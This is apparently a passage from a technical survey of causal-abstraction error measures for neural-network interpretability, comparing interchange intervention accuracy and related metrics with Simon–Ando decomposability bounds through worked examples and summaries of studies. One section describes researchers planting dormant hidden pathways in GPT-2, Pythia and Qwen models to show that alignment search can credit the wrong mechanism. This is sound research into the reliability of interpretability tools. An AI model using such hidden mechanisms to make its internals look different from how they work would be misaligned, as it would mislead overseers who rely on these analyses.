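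It is unclear which total to use. Braun and colleagues doubt that a decomposition should have to withstand every harmful combination of removals. An optimiser that controls thousands of removals at once can probably align effects that no real text would. But the hand-built network of circuits in superposition had much larger errors than predicted by a calculation that assumed independent errors.

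A small virtual weight does not guarantee a small effect. A weight of 0.01 from a feature with an activation of 50 contributes as much as a weight of 0.5 from a feature with an activation of 1. Either contribution might have no effect on a neuron far below its threshold, but might switch on a neuron just below it.

Courtois's error analysis avoids part of this problem because its maximum coupling already adds up the probabilities of every route out of a block, and probabilities can't be negative, so small links never cancel. For a subspace, the corresponding measure would be the combined effect of everything outside it, including the activations and the nonlinear functions, measured on the inputs where that effect is largest. None of these studies measured this for the subspaces of a trained language model. They measured overlaps between pairs of components, the effects of removing individual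 weights, or changes in the output after removing many parts at once.

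## Causal-abstraction error measures compared with the Simon–Ando bounds

Measurements of coupling describe how a network's parts influence one another, but not how good a causal model with one variable per part would be. Researchers judge that with abstraction errors, which measure the difference between the simple model's predictions under interventions and what the network does.

### Worst-case and average errors

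Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, build their measures from a single test. Let L be the detailed model, H the simple one and τ the alignment map. Each permitted intervention i on L has a matching intervention ω(i) on H. The letter u stands for the outside conditions, which for a network are its input. The error of one test is

e(i, u) = d(τ(L(i, u)), H(ω(i), u))

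The first state comes from intervening on the detailed model and translating the result. The second comes from translating the intervention and running the simple model with it. The researcher chooses how to measure the distance d between the two states, since different researchers care about different variables.

The worst-case error is the largest e(i, u) over all permitted interventions and all conditions, and it is zero only if H is an exact abstraction. When the conditions have probabilities, Beckers and colleagues also define weaker measures:

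- The expected error averages e(i, u) over the conditions and then takes the worst intervention.
- The chance of a serious error is the probability that e(i, u) is at least some threshold β, again for the worst intervention.
- A further version also averages over the different ways of carrying out each intervention on the simple model, and therefore needs a probability for each way.

Geiger and colleagues give a more general form with three open choices: a function that compares two states, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic, such as the mean, that turns the comparisons into one number. In one of their examples, the detailed model adds two whole numbers, and the alignment map keeps only the last digit of each number. The simple model adds the two last digits and keeps the carry. For 7 + 8, the detailed model gives 15, which the map turns into 5, while the simple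 model gives 15. The error is 10 for the 45 of 100 digit pairs that produce a carry, and 0 for the rest. The mean error is therefore 4.5, the worst-case error is 10, and the two models agree on 55 percent of the pairs.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is a special case of this form in which the comparison gives 1 for matching outputs and 0 otherwise, and the statistic is the mean. IIA therefore doesn't measure how large an error is, and it doesn't detect errors in a variable that leave the output unchanged. Rare failures also barely affect it. In the shapes example, a single mismatch among the 6,561 swaps would leave IIA at 99.98 percent but raise the worst-case error, using the same comparison of outputs, from 0 to 1.

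If a variable occupies a subspace instead of a set of neurons, the researcher changes coordinates, makes the swap and changes back. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that computes "x1 and x2" after rotating its two inputs by 20 degrees. Its two neurons hold

y1 = 0.94x1 + 0.34x2

y2 = −0.34x1 + 0.94x2

and it outputs True if 1.28y1 + 0.60y2 equals 2, apart from rounding. Suppose the base input is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0). Taking x1 from the source should give (1, 1) and the answer True. Copying y1 alone gives a total of 1.77, so the network answers False. If we undo the rotation, replace the first coordinate and rotate again, the total is 2 and the answer is True. IIA therefore depends on the chosen coordinates as well as on the network. When a program searches for the rotation that gives the best agreement, some of that agreement may come from the search.

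### An accuracy worked out by hand

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check on paper. The simple model again computes "x1 and x2", with one intermediate variable for each input. The network has two neurons:

h1 = 0.45x1 + 0.05x2

h2 = 0.05x1 + 0.50x2

The network outputs True if h1 + h2 − 1 is greater than zero. We can treat each input and its neuron as a block, and the two weights of 0.05 as the coupling between blocks.

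| Input | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, True | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| True, False | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 |
| False, True | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 |
| False, False | 0 | 0 | −1.00 |

The network is right on all four inputs. To test the first variable, we take h1 from a source input and h2 from a base input, which gives 16 combinations. The simple model answers True in four of them, where the source has x1 true and the base has x2 true. The network's outputs in those four cases are

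- 0.50 + 0.55 − 1 = 0.05
- 0.50 + 0.50 − 1 = 0
- 0.45 + 0.55 − 1 = 0
- 0.45 + 0.50 − 1 = −0.05

Only the first sum is greater than zero, so the network's output differs from the simple model's in three cases. It correctly outputs False in the other twelve. Swapping h2 instead gives the same four sums and three more mismatches. The network therefore matches the simple model on 26 of 32 swaps, and IIA is 81.25 percent.

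In four of the six mismatches, the network's output is exactly zero. If zero counted as True, the network's results without interventions would stay the same, but interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) would rise to 93.75 percent.

In the paper, a single training update on the result of one swap then raises IIA to 100 percent by increasing the weights inside the blocks and adjusting the output stage. The simple model is now an exact abstraction for these swaps, although the cross-weights that couple the blocks both remain at 0.05.

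### Predicting an error and measuring one

A Simon–Ando bound limits the aggregate model's error before anyone compares that model with the full system, whereas IIA is calculated from such a comparison. The formula for IIA contains no term for coupling, settling or depth, so we can't use it to explain why a simple model works or to predict whether the model will work on a different kind of input.

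The worst-case error of Beckers and colleagues is closer to a Simon–Ando bound because it covers every permitted case. But it is a definition and doesn't indicate how large the error will be, which Simon–Ando theory can predict. Suppose the permitted interventions put the four-state Markov chain in any one of its states, and d is the difference between the true chance of being in the second block and the aggregate model's estimate. The worst-case error over the whole run is then about 0.006, which is of the same order as the coupling, as the theory predicts.

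Scoring the aggregate model by IIA's method would lose this information. Suppose we compare only which block is more likely. In both the chain and its aggregate model, this is always the block in which the chain started, so they agree 100 percent of the time. An aggregate model with a crossing probability of 0.1 per step, twenty times the true value, would get the same score, even though its probability of being in the other block after ten steps would be 45 percent, when the true figure is about 5 percent.

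IIA can support a statistical guarantee. If 1,000 randomly chosen swaps produce no mismatch, we can be 95 percent confident that the true mismatch rate is below 0.3 percent. This bound applies only to swaps drawn in the same way, and no sample can rule out a rare failure. Checking every swap is possible with 81 inputs but not with a language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 ten-token prompts.

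### From weak coupling to a guaranteed accuracy

Under some conditions, weak coupling does guarantee a minimum IIA. The argument below is a derivation made for this comparison, not a published theorem.

Suppose we remove from a network the cross-block terms that have no counterpart in the simple model, and the simple model is an exact abstraction of the resulting decoupled network. Suppose also that each swap replaces whole blocks, and that restoring the removed terms changes every logit (output score) by at most δ in every intervened run.

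Consider a run in which the decoupled network's highest logit is a and its next highest is b. In the full network, the first is at least a − δ, and every other logit is at most b + δ. The order can't change if

a − δ > b + δ

which means that the logit margin, a − b, is greater than 2δ. The full network then gives the same answer as the decoupled one, which is also the simple model's answer. Therefore

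IIA ≥ the share of intervened runs in which the decoupled network's margin exceeds 2δ

Runs with smaller margins may also agree, so this is only a lower limit.

With η = 0.01, the earlier error bound for 32 layers was 0.32 when K was 1 and 2.01 when K was 1.1. We can use these figures for δ if the limit η also holds in intervened runs, the output stage doesn't magnify the error, and we measure distance by the largest error in any one block, so that combining blocks from two runs can't increase it. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that the margins are spread evenly between 0 and 8.

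| δ | Margin needed | How much likelier the top answer must be than the next | Guaranteed IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0.64 | 1.9 times | 92% |
| 2.01 | 4.02 | 56 times | 50% |

The same coupling per layer can therefore give a useful guarantee or a weak one, depending on how much the layers amplify errors. If no margin exceeded 4.02, the second guarantee would be 0 percent, which any network meets.

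The small network for "x1 and x2", for example, compares its single output with a fixed threshold of zero, so the output only has to be further than δ from zero. After training, the weights inside the blocks are 0.5012 and 0.5512, the output weights are 1.0231 and 1.0256, and the constant is −0.9488. Without the cross-weights, the output is 0.129 when both variables are true and at most −0.38 otherwise, so the decoupled network computes the right function. Restoring the cross-weights moves the output by at most 0.05 × (1.0231 + 1.0256), or 0.102. Since this is less than 0.129, the argument guarantees an IIA of 100 percent without testing any swaps. The argument doesn't apply before training, because without its cross-weights the network outputs 0.45 + 0.50 − 1 = −0.05 for two true inputs and so returns False.

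A proposition by Beckers and colleagues has a similar structure. Suppose H is an exact abstraction of one detailed model, and that model's predictions are always within α of a second detailed model's. Then H is an approximate abstraction of the second model with error at most kα, where k is the largest factor by which the alignment map stretches the relevant distances. Here the first model is the decoupled network and the second is the full network. If the map picks out the highest logit, k can be very large, because a tiny change near a tie can switch the answer. The margin condition avoids this problem by counting only runs that are far enough from a tie.

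The assumption that the simple model exactly abstracts the decoupled network is strong. It is needed in place of settling, because weak coupling only justifies removing the cross-block terms. If the simple model matches the decoupled network on most swaps but not all, the guarantee covers only the runs with both a match and a large enough margin.

If we find δ by running the full network on every swap, we could calculate IIA directly from the same runs. The argument therefore saves work only if δ comes from the weights or from measurements on a much smaller set of runs.

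### High accuracy with strong coupling

The implication doesn't run the other way. Consider another network for "x1 and x2", with much stronger coupling:

h1 = x1 + 0.4x2

h2 = 0.4x1 + x2

The network answers True if h1 + h2 is greater than 1.9. The sum is at least 1 + 1 = 2 when the answer after a swap should be True, and at most 1.4 + 0.4 = 1.8 when it should be False. All 32 swaps therefore match the simple model, and interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100 percent, even though each cross-weight is 40 percent as large as the weights inside the blocks.

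The margin argument guarantees much less. Removing the cross-weights can change the output by 0.8, while the decoupled network's output is only 0.1 above the threshold when both variables are true. The guarantee therefore covers only the 75 percent of swaps (24) for which the answer is False.

The coupling can be arbitrarily strong without lowering IIA. We could add a neuron to the second block that holds 100 times the first input but has no effect on the output. The first block would then strongly influence the second block's state, but IIA would stay at 100 percent.

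A high IIA shows that, on the tested swaps, the influences missing from the simple model didn't change the answer. Those influences may have been weak, irrelevant to the output or too small to overcome a wide margin, so a high IIA is not evidence that the network is nearly decomposable.

### Whether real inputs can replace short-run equilibrium

In the Simon–Ando theorem, a block's aggregate has a definite effect because the block has settled. An interchange intervention does not rely on settling, but it copies values from a real run, so it never sets a block to an arbitrary combination of numbers.

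There is a good case for treating this restriction as a substitute. Beckers and colleagues point out that someone who sets a room to 70°F doesn't consider overheating one corner and freezing the rest until the average is 70°F. A heater with a fan would probably spread the heat fairly evenly. They argue that an abstraction is often meant to leave out such rare cases, just as the ideal gas law applies only to gases in equilibrium. Taking the largest error over every conceivable state would therefore be too strict. Geiger and colleagues build a similar restriction into IIA by defining a block's alignment map only on states that some input produces.

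However, a state can come from a real input without being settled. For example, both arrangements of the exchanged offices could occur on real mornings, with the same average temperature but different heat flows. Copying one of the two states preserves this difference, which settling would remove.

The untrained network for "x1 and x2" has the same problem. When both base inputs are true, the sources (True, True) and (True, False) both set the first variable to "true", but the first source gives an output of 0.05 and the answer True, while the second gives 0 and the answer False. The effect of setting the variable to "true" therefore depends on the source, even though both values of h1 come from real inputs.

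After training, the same two swaps give 0.232 and 0.181. The gap is still about 0.05, but both are now well above zero. IIA has improved because the outputs have moved away from the threshold, even though the first neuron's value still depends on the second input as much as before.

A swap may also produce a combination of blocks that no input produces. Taking h1 from (True, False) and h2 from (False, True) puts the untrained network in the state (0.45, 0.50), which isn't one of the four states in its table. *Phenomenological Causality* illustrates the general problem with a system whose possible states lie on an ellipse. On a circle of radius 1, for example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both possible, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. In a physical system, the constraint would force the other coordinate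 to change too. An interchange intervention instead holds the rest of the base state fixed at the moment of the swap, and later layers process the result.

Finally, equilibrium and random swaps weight a block's internal states differently. Once the four-state chain has settled inside its first block, it leaves that block with probability 0.005 per step. If we instead copied starting states from a set of runs in which 90 percent of those that began in the first block began in state 1, the probability would be 0.009. This probability depends on the set of runs, and the third measure of Beckers and colleagues makes that dependence explicit.

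Interchange interventions therefore substitute only partly for equilibrium within a block. They make each intervention definite and exclude many artificial states, but the block's internal details can still matter. We could test whether they do more directly by fixing the base input and the value of the variable, trying many source inputs that share that value, and measuring how much the logits vary. A small variation would mean that the block affects the output as if it had reached equilibrium. IIA reflects this variation only when it changes the answer.

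### Adding up errors across levels

Researchers may reach a small causal model in stages, first grouping neurons into features and then grouping features into a few variables. If they know the error of each stage, they would like to bound the total error. This error comes from describing the same network more coarsely at each stage, unlike error that grows with depth because later layers can magnify a mistake.

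*Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* shows that KL divergence is a poor measure for this purpose. In its example, two air conditioners affect the temperature of a room. The first simplification removes one air conditioner's influence, and the second removes the other's. When both air conditioners are at their highest setting, the KL divergence is 0.22 for the first simplification and 0.39 for the second. The divergence between the original and final models is 1.52, which exceeds the sum of 0.61.

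KL divergence weights each disagreement by how likely the event is in the more detailed of the two models. The original model gives a temperature above 1 a probability of 39 percent. By the model's formulas, this falls to about 17 percent after the first simplification and about 1 percent after the second. (The paper prints the last figure as 0.01 percent, apparently meaning a probability of 0.01.) The fall from 17 to 1 percent adds little to the second step's divergence because the event is already fairly rare in the middle model, but a direct comparison of the first and last models gives the event a weight of 39 percent. The paper proves that the divergence between the first and last models can be as large as we like even when the divergence at each step is as small as we like.

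The paper's own error measure avoids this. The two steps have errors of 0.20 and 0.22, and the total error is 0.37, below their sum of 0.42. The paper proves that the total never exceeds the sum. The measure also doesn't require a distance between states of the simple model. The paper argues against requiring one because researchers would have to decide how much each new variable matters before knowing whether it is any good.

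The similar triangle inequality in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* requires compatible interventions across levels, a condition that can fail in a network. For example, if the first stage permits swaps only of two whole subspaces, and the second stage defines a variable from half of each, then no permitted swap in the middle model sets that variable alone. The inequality therefore doesn't apply to that variable.

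IIA combines in a similar way, because the final model can disagree with the network on a swap only if at least one of the two stages has a mismatch. If the middle model matches the network on 95 percent of swaps, and the final model matches the middle one on 90 percent of the corresponding swaps, the final model matches the network on at least 85 percent. This bound holds only if both accuracies are measured on the same swaps, translated from one level to the next.

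### A bound based on prediction error

The nearest published counterpart to a Simon–Ando bound is in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*. The paper assumes that the variables of the detailed system influence one another only through a small number of factors, for example 3 factors for 96 neurons. Each factor calculates a value from some of the variables and passes it on to others. The paper calls this structure low-rank because two narrow tables are enough to reconstruct all the links between variables, one listing which variables feed each factor and the other listing which variables each factor feeds.

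If a system has this form and we know the factors, a causal model of the factors alone is an exact abstraction. In practice, a program has to learn the factors from data, including data from interventions, by trying to predict each variable from them. Let R be the expected squared error of these predictions, added up over all the variables. Suppose that the functions from variables to factors have Lipschitz constant A, and those from factors to variables have Lipschitz constant B. If each function has only one input and each value feeds only one function, the bound for m factors simplifies to

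abstraction error ≤ 2A²R(1 + q + q² + … + q^(m−1)), where q = 2A²B²

The abstraction error here is the expected squared distance between the factor values calculated from the detailed system and those the simple model predicts. In the general case, the bound also depends on how many links each variable and factor has.

This is the same kind of sum as in the bound for weakly coupled blocks, with the prediction error R in place of η. Here q determines how much the error can grow from one factor to the next. With three factors, the bound is 14R if both Lipschitz constants are 1 and about 511R if both are 1.5. The factor of 2 in q comes from an inequality in the proof, so the bound grows quickly even when no function stretches distances.

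R includes any influence between variables that bypasses the factors, so weak coupling outside the factors would help keep R small. But R also includes every other failure of the learned functions to fit the data, and we can calculate it only after training. The bound based on R therefore predicts one error from another, whereas a Simon–Ando bound predicts an error from the strength of the coupling. The R-based bound also limits the average error over the chosen interventions, not the worst case.

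Low rank limits the number of channels through which variables can influence one another, whereas weak coupling limits the strength of that influence. Two groups of neurons could be strongly coupled through a single factor, which would suit this method but violate Simon and Ando's assumption of weak coupling.

The paper tests the method on five small networks trained to decide whether a number up to one million is divisible by 6. Each has three hidden layers of 32 neurons. The method learned three factors from the 96 neurons, which the researchers compared with concepts a person might use, such as divisibility by 2 and by 3. The factors scored an average of 0.72 for relevant concepts and 0.07 for irrelevant ones, such as divisibility by 7, on a scale from 0 to 1 that also captures nonlinear relationships. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2.

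The match was weaker for divisibility by 3, at 0.32. The paper notes that low scores are hard to interpret, because a network might use a different method that works only up to one million. The learning method also requires knowing the right number of factors in advance. The experiment measured how well the factors matched the concepts but didn't compare the actual abstraction error with the bound, so we don't know how loose the bound is even for these small networks.

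## Experiments that test interchange intervention accuracy

To test interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), researchers need systems whose correct explanation they know, so that they can substitute wrong explanations and see how those score. They rarely know the correct explanation for a trained language model. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* instead uses ten simulated systems, each with an agreed high-level explanation, and deliberately introduces errors into those explanations.

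### Deliberately broken explanations

One system is a gas of particles that attract and repel one another, which the ideal gas law describes by pressure, volume and temperature. The others are a population of predators and prey, heat spreading in one and two dimensions, a magnet, a gene network, a logic circuit, a transistor circuit, the MOS 6502 processor, and a small transformer that ranks the numbers in a list using weights set by a compiler. A broken explanation might reverse the ranking or put the wrong gate in a circuit.

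The paper compares more than thirty measures. Some check only whether the simple model and the detailed system give the same outputs on ordinary inputs. Others compare how the outputs respond to changed inputs, or what information the internal states carry. Only measures based on interventions reliably separated valid explanations from invalid ones, and some of those did much better than others.

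The paper's own measure, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE), averages errors of the kind Beckers and colleagues defined. One version sets some of the simple model's variables to random values, then puts the detailed system into a random state that the alignment map translates into those values.

Some of these interventions also assign random values to the unmapped variables, which are the parts of the detailed system that the simple model leaves out. If the simple model is accurate, this should change nothing, so any change counts as an error.

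Six small tests show where the measures differ. Each test pairs a correct model with a wrong one that either agrees with it on ordinary inputs or fails only under particular interventions.

| Test | Fault in the wrong model | IIA | CAE, unmapped variables left alone | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Omits a resource that affects the number of prey | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| 2 | Omits a backup path to the output | Missed | Missed | Detected |
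| 3 | Gives an intermediate variable the wrong value | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| 4 | Adds a false link from the intermediate variable to the output | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| 5 | Has the wrong rule for a value that no input produces | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| 6 | Omits the link from the intermediate variable to the output | Missed | Detected | Detected |

In test 3, the system computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3. The wrong model has m = 3x and z = 2m/3 + 3, so both give z = 2x + 3. If a swap takes m from a run with x = 4, then m is 8 in the system and 12 in the wrong model, but z is 11 in both. IIA compares only the outputs, so it finds no error. CAE can set m to the same number in both. If that number is 6, the system outputs 9 and the wrong model outputs 7.

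Tests 1 and 2 involve unmodelled coupling. In test 2, the output is on if m is on, or if exactly one of two unmapped variables, a and b, is on. The wrong model includes only m. In runs without intervention, a and b are always equal, and swaps only copy values from such runs. No swap therefore activates the path through a and b, so IIA can't detect it. The full CAE detects it by changing a and b separately.

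In two tests, IIA gave the opposite of the result its definition suggests. In test 6, copying the intermediate variable from another run should change the system's output but not the wrong model's, so IIA should have detected the error, but it didn't. In test 5, the two models disagree only at a value that no run produces, so copying from real runs should never reveal the fault, yet IIA detected it. The paper doesn't explain either result, and the way it sampled swaps may be responsible. The failures in tests 1 to 3 follow from what IIA measures, so they are more reliable evidence against it.

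At most two of the ten benchmark systems have unmapped variables (the paper's appendices disagree about the logic circuit), so the evidence for intervening on these variables comes mainly from the two tests built to show the problem with not doing so. Intervening on them matters much more in neural networks, where a simple model leaves nearly all variables unmapped. But setting them to random values can put a system into states it would never otherwise reach. In test 5, this raised the correct model's error and made the wrong model harder to distinguish from it.

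### Rare errors and settled gases

For most systems, 30 sampled interventions were enough for CAE to separate a valid explanation from an invalid one almost every time. The gas needed more because its measurements varied more.

The number of interventions needed to detect a fault depends on how often the fault appears. For the compiled transformer, one wrong model gives the first number in a list the highest rank whenever it is the smallest, which happens once in n for a list of n different numbers. A 95 percent chance of detecting this fault took roughly 2.5n interventions, or about 38 for a list of 15. If a fault appears in 1 percent of interventions, a sample of 30 misses it about 74 percent of the time. CAE, like IIA, is an average, so it can miss a strong coupling that acts rarely.

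CAE rises gradually as the interactions that a model leaves out matter more. The ideal gas law assumes that particles never interact, which is nearly true of a thin gas, and its CAE there was 0.02. The error rose steadily as the gas became denser. The van der Waals equation accounts for the particles' size and attraction, and its CAE stayed below 0.05 up to a higher density, but both laws had failed by nine times the starting density.

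The paper describes none of the ten systems as having fast and slow parts. The magnet might have had them, because its simulator can let atoms vibrate while their spins flip, but the benchmark holds the atoms still. The closest thing to a test of settling is a comparison of a gas in and out of equilibrium. For the two laws in three arrangements of cause and effect, CAE was between 0.01 and 0.05 in equilibrium and between 0.54 and 0.59 out of equilibrium. CAE therefore rises when an aggregate fails because its system hasn't settled, but it also rises when interactions are strong, as in the dense gas, so a high CAE doesn't show which is the cause.

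For errors to add up across levels, the sampling frequencies of the interventions must also be compatible. Choosing interventions on the final model and translating them down through the middle model must give the same mix of interventions as choosing them at each level directly. Suppose the middle model contains a digit from 0 to 9, the final model records only whether it is zero, and every value at each level is equally likely. The condition fails because zero comes up half the time in the final model but a tenth of the time in the middle one. The total error could then depend heavily on a case that had little weight in the first stage. If the final model instead recorded whether the digit is even, the condition would hold, because five digits are even and five are odd. The proof measures the distance between probability distributions by total variation, the largest difference in the probability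 they give to any event.

### Alignment maps that fit any network

CAE takes the alignment map as given. For a neural network, researchers usually have to learn the map. The standard method, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains the map so that the network's outputs match the algorithm's after swaps. A flexible enough map can achieve this without revealing anything about the network.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any invertible function, one exists that gives perfect agreement between any algorithm for a task and any network, under five assumptions:

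- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions suggest how such a map can work. Because every input produces a different state, the map can identify the input from the state, calculate the algorithm's variable and put the result in some of its coordinates. After a swap, the inverse map can turn the new combination of coordinates into a state that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. In effect, the map carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to turn the final state into an output.

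Sutter and colleagues also showed that training can find such maps. One of their tasks has the same form as the shapes task, but uses short lists of numbers instead of shapes. When they used linear maps on a small trained network, IIA fell sharply in the third layer, which suggests that the network no longer kept the two comparisons separate there. With nonlinear maps, IIA no longer fell sharply, which removed the evidence for that conclusion. Even in a network with random weights, the most complex map reached an IIA above 80 percent.

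Another task uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. Nonlinear maps gave nearly perfect IIA for untrained Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models can't do the task even after training. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, but IIA can evidently be high even when the network doesn't.

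For one algorithm, which copies the first item into a variable and compares the items afterwards, IIA stayed near 50 percent whatever map the researchers used. They attribute this to the limited capacity of their nonlinear map, since the network's states did seem to contain the item. An algorithm can pass the test because the map is too strong, and if this explanation is right, it can also fail because the map is too weak.

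Restricting the map to linear functions restores some of the measure's value. The theorem no longer applies, and in the 410-million-parameter model, IIA under a linear map rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. But it was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may account for part of the IIA. Sutter and colleagues find linear maps intuitively more convincing but say they can't justify this formally. The restriction also assumes that networks store variables in linear subspaces, which is part of what such an analysis is meant to find out.

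Another defence is to test the map on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, IIA was low. Testing it on new sentences with familiar names had not exposed the problem. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* proposes other safeguards, such as intervening on several variables at once and on unmapped variables, but acknowledges that they don't rule out contrived maps.

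A flexible map can hide coupling of any strength, and linear maps can do this to a lesser extent. In the strongly coupled network for "x1 and x2", where h1 = x1 + 0.4x2 and h2 = 0.4x1 + x2, the combination (h1 − 0.4h2)/0.84 equals x1 exactly. The coupling vanishes in the new coordinates, much as it did when the sum and difference replaced x and y. Finding such simple coordinates is informative because most networks don't have them. But an unrestricted map can produce suitable coordinates for almost any network, including a random one, so its success is not evidence of separate blocks.

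### States that the network never reaches

Even with a linear map, a swap can succeed for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) started the debate about this by studying what happens when a researcher copies only one direction of a state from another run.

Suppose a state has two directions, c and d. The value of c is 1 for one kind of input and −1 for another, but nothing later in the network uses it. The value of d would affect the output, but it is 0 on every input. Neither direction explains the network's answers. If we copy the component along the direction halfway between them from an input with c = 1 into a run with c = −1, the state (c, d) moves from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The output changes because d is now nonzero. If we had copied the whole state, it would have become (1, 0), and the output would have stayed the same.

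*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case from the original study. Copying one direction in an MLP layer reduced the gap between two answers' scores by 46.7 percent, while copying the whole layer increased the gap slightly, by 8 percent.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that intuitive and desirable explanations can meet Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion, so a researcher who screened for illusions would reject some good explanations. They attributed the examples found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. Geiger is an author of both papers. The disagreement was partly about how often the problem arises, which a constructed example or a definition can't settle.

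*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) showed that interventions often produce unnatural states. Swapping single coordinates will eventually produce one, as in the example of the circle, unless the natural states fill a box with sides parallel to the axes. The paper also tested three popular kinds of intervention, including DAS on a 7-billion-parameter language model. Each produced states that differed from natural ones more than two samples of natural states differed from each other.

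If an intervention produces an unnatural state, many claims still hold as long as later layers ignore the unnatural part. The result is misleading if the intervention activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that natural inputs leave inactive. Grant and colleagues give a small example in which the network adds up three ReLU units and answers A if the total is above zero. Natural inputs of type A activate the first or second unit, and those of type B activate none. Adding the average difference between the two types to a type B state makes one of the two type B states produce the answer A, but only through the third unit, which no natural input activates.

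An alignment can have high IIA even when its altered states are far from natural ones. In a simulated task, Grant and colleagues trained one alignment in the usual way and another to keep altered states close to natural ones with the same variable values. IIA was 99.7 percent for the first and 99.9 percent for the second, yet the first alignment's altered states were more than four times as far from the natural distribution as the second's. Alignments with more unnatural states also tended to do worse when the researchers applied them to new classes.

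### Hidden pathways planted in language models

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B to measure how readily interventions act through them. Each planted unit switches on only if its input exceeds the highest value any test prompt produces, so the models behave normally on those prompts. The researchers can then switch the pathways off to see which interventions depended on them.

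Liu and Chen trained DAS on the altered models. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". For the three kinds of planted pathway that push individual neurons outside their normal range, 81 to 100 percent of the successful DAS interventions on this task got more than half of their effect from the planted pathways. On a grammar task about singular and plural verbs, the share was at most 7 percent in GPT-2 but reached 47 to 76 percent in Qwen. DAS is trained to find whatever changes the answer, and the planted pathway was often easier to use than the model's own.

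In GPT-2, Liu and Chen then penalised DAS for producing unnatural activity in later layers. On the pronoun task, its success rate fell from 94–98 percent to 87–89 percent, while the share of successes that relied mainly on planted pathways fell from almost all to less than 5 percent. A researcher who chose the alignment with the higher IIA would therefore have wrongly chosen the one that relied mainly on planted pathways.

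These pathways are an extreme form of unmodelled coupling. They have no effect on any of the natural test prompts, so measuring coupling on those prompts would not reveal them, but they can determine the result of a swap. That result counts as a success under IIA, so the coupling raises the score when it should lower it.

Measuring how far an altered state lies from natural states did not help identify which successful interventions depended on a planted pathway. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at picking them out, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The altered states in these interventions tended to be closer to natural states than those in genuine successes. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision.

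One proposed test reruns the intervention while holding each later neuron within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. When the pathways pushed individual neurons out of range, the test scored 0.82 or higher in every model. When each neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual, it scored between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Comparing whole patterns of activity with natural ones helped in some cases, but no version worked reliably.

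Experiments with planted pathways can't measure how common natural pathways are, so Liu and Chen also tested the original models. With standard interventions, at most 0.8 percent of successes in any model and task depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range. This only partly supports Wu and colleagues' view that the problem may be uncommon in practice, because the same test detected at most 2.6 percent of the successes that used planted pathways with every neuron within its normal range.

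Qwen was an exception when the researchers barred DAS from the directions that normally carry the answer. On the grammar task, 49 of its 154 successes then relied heavily on out-of-range activity. These may be naturally occurring cases of reaching the right answer through the wrong mechanism, but Liu and Chen can't confirm this without knowing the model's real mechanism.

### Higher accuracy on fewer inputs

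A simple model with an interchange intervention accuracy of 80 percent may be nearly right on every input, or right on some inputs and wrong on others. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) explored the second possibility with GPT-2 small, which they fine-tuned to add three numbers from 1 to 10.

The experiments tested several candidates for an intermediate variable. Up to layer 4, the network held the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 it held only their total. Between those layers, the sum of the first two numbers matched the swaps better than the other partial sums did, but no partial sum matched every swap. A trivial model, whose only intermediate variable is the final answer, had an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 percent at every layer. A perfect score is therefore informative about internal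 structure only if the simple model specifies some of that structure.

To address this, they use different simple models for different inputs. They first score each candidate model on swaps between pairs of inputs, then assign it as many inputs as possible while keeping the average score above a chosen threshold. The remaining inputs go to the trivial model. They report IIA together with the share of inputs that a non-trivial model covers.

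A second task, evaluating short Boolean expressions, has 64 possible inputs. At 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the single models covered at most half of the inputs, while one combination of models covered 75 percent and another covered 88 percent. At a threshold of 80 percent, every model covered all the inputs, so coverage at that threshold does not distinguish them.

Combined models suit a network whose coupling varies with its input. But the procedure chooses each group of inputs using the same swaps that it later scores, and a group's score includes only swaps between its own members. If an unmodelled influence changes the answer for certain inputs, the procedure tends to assign those inputs to the trivial model. The coupling then lowers coverage instead of interchange intervention accuracy.
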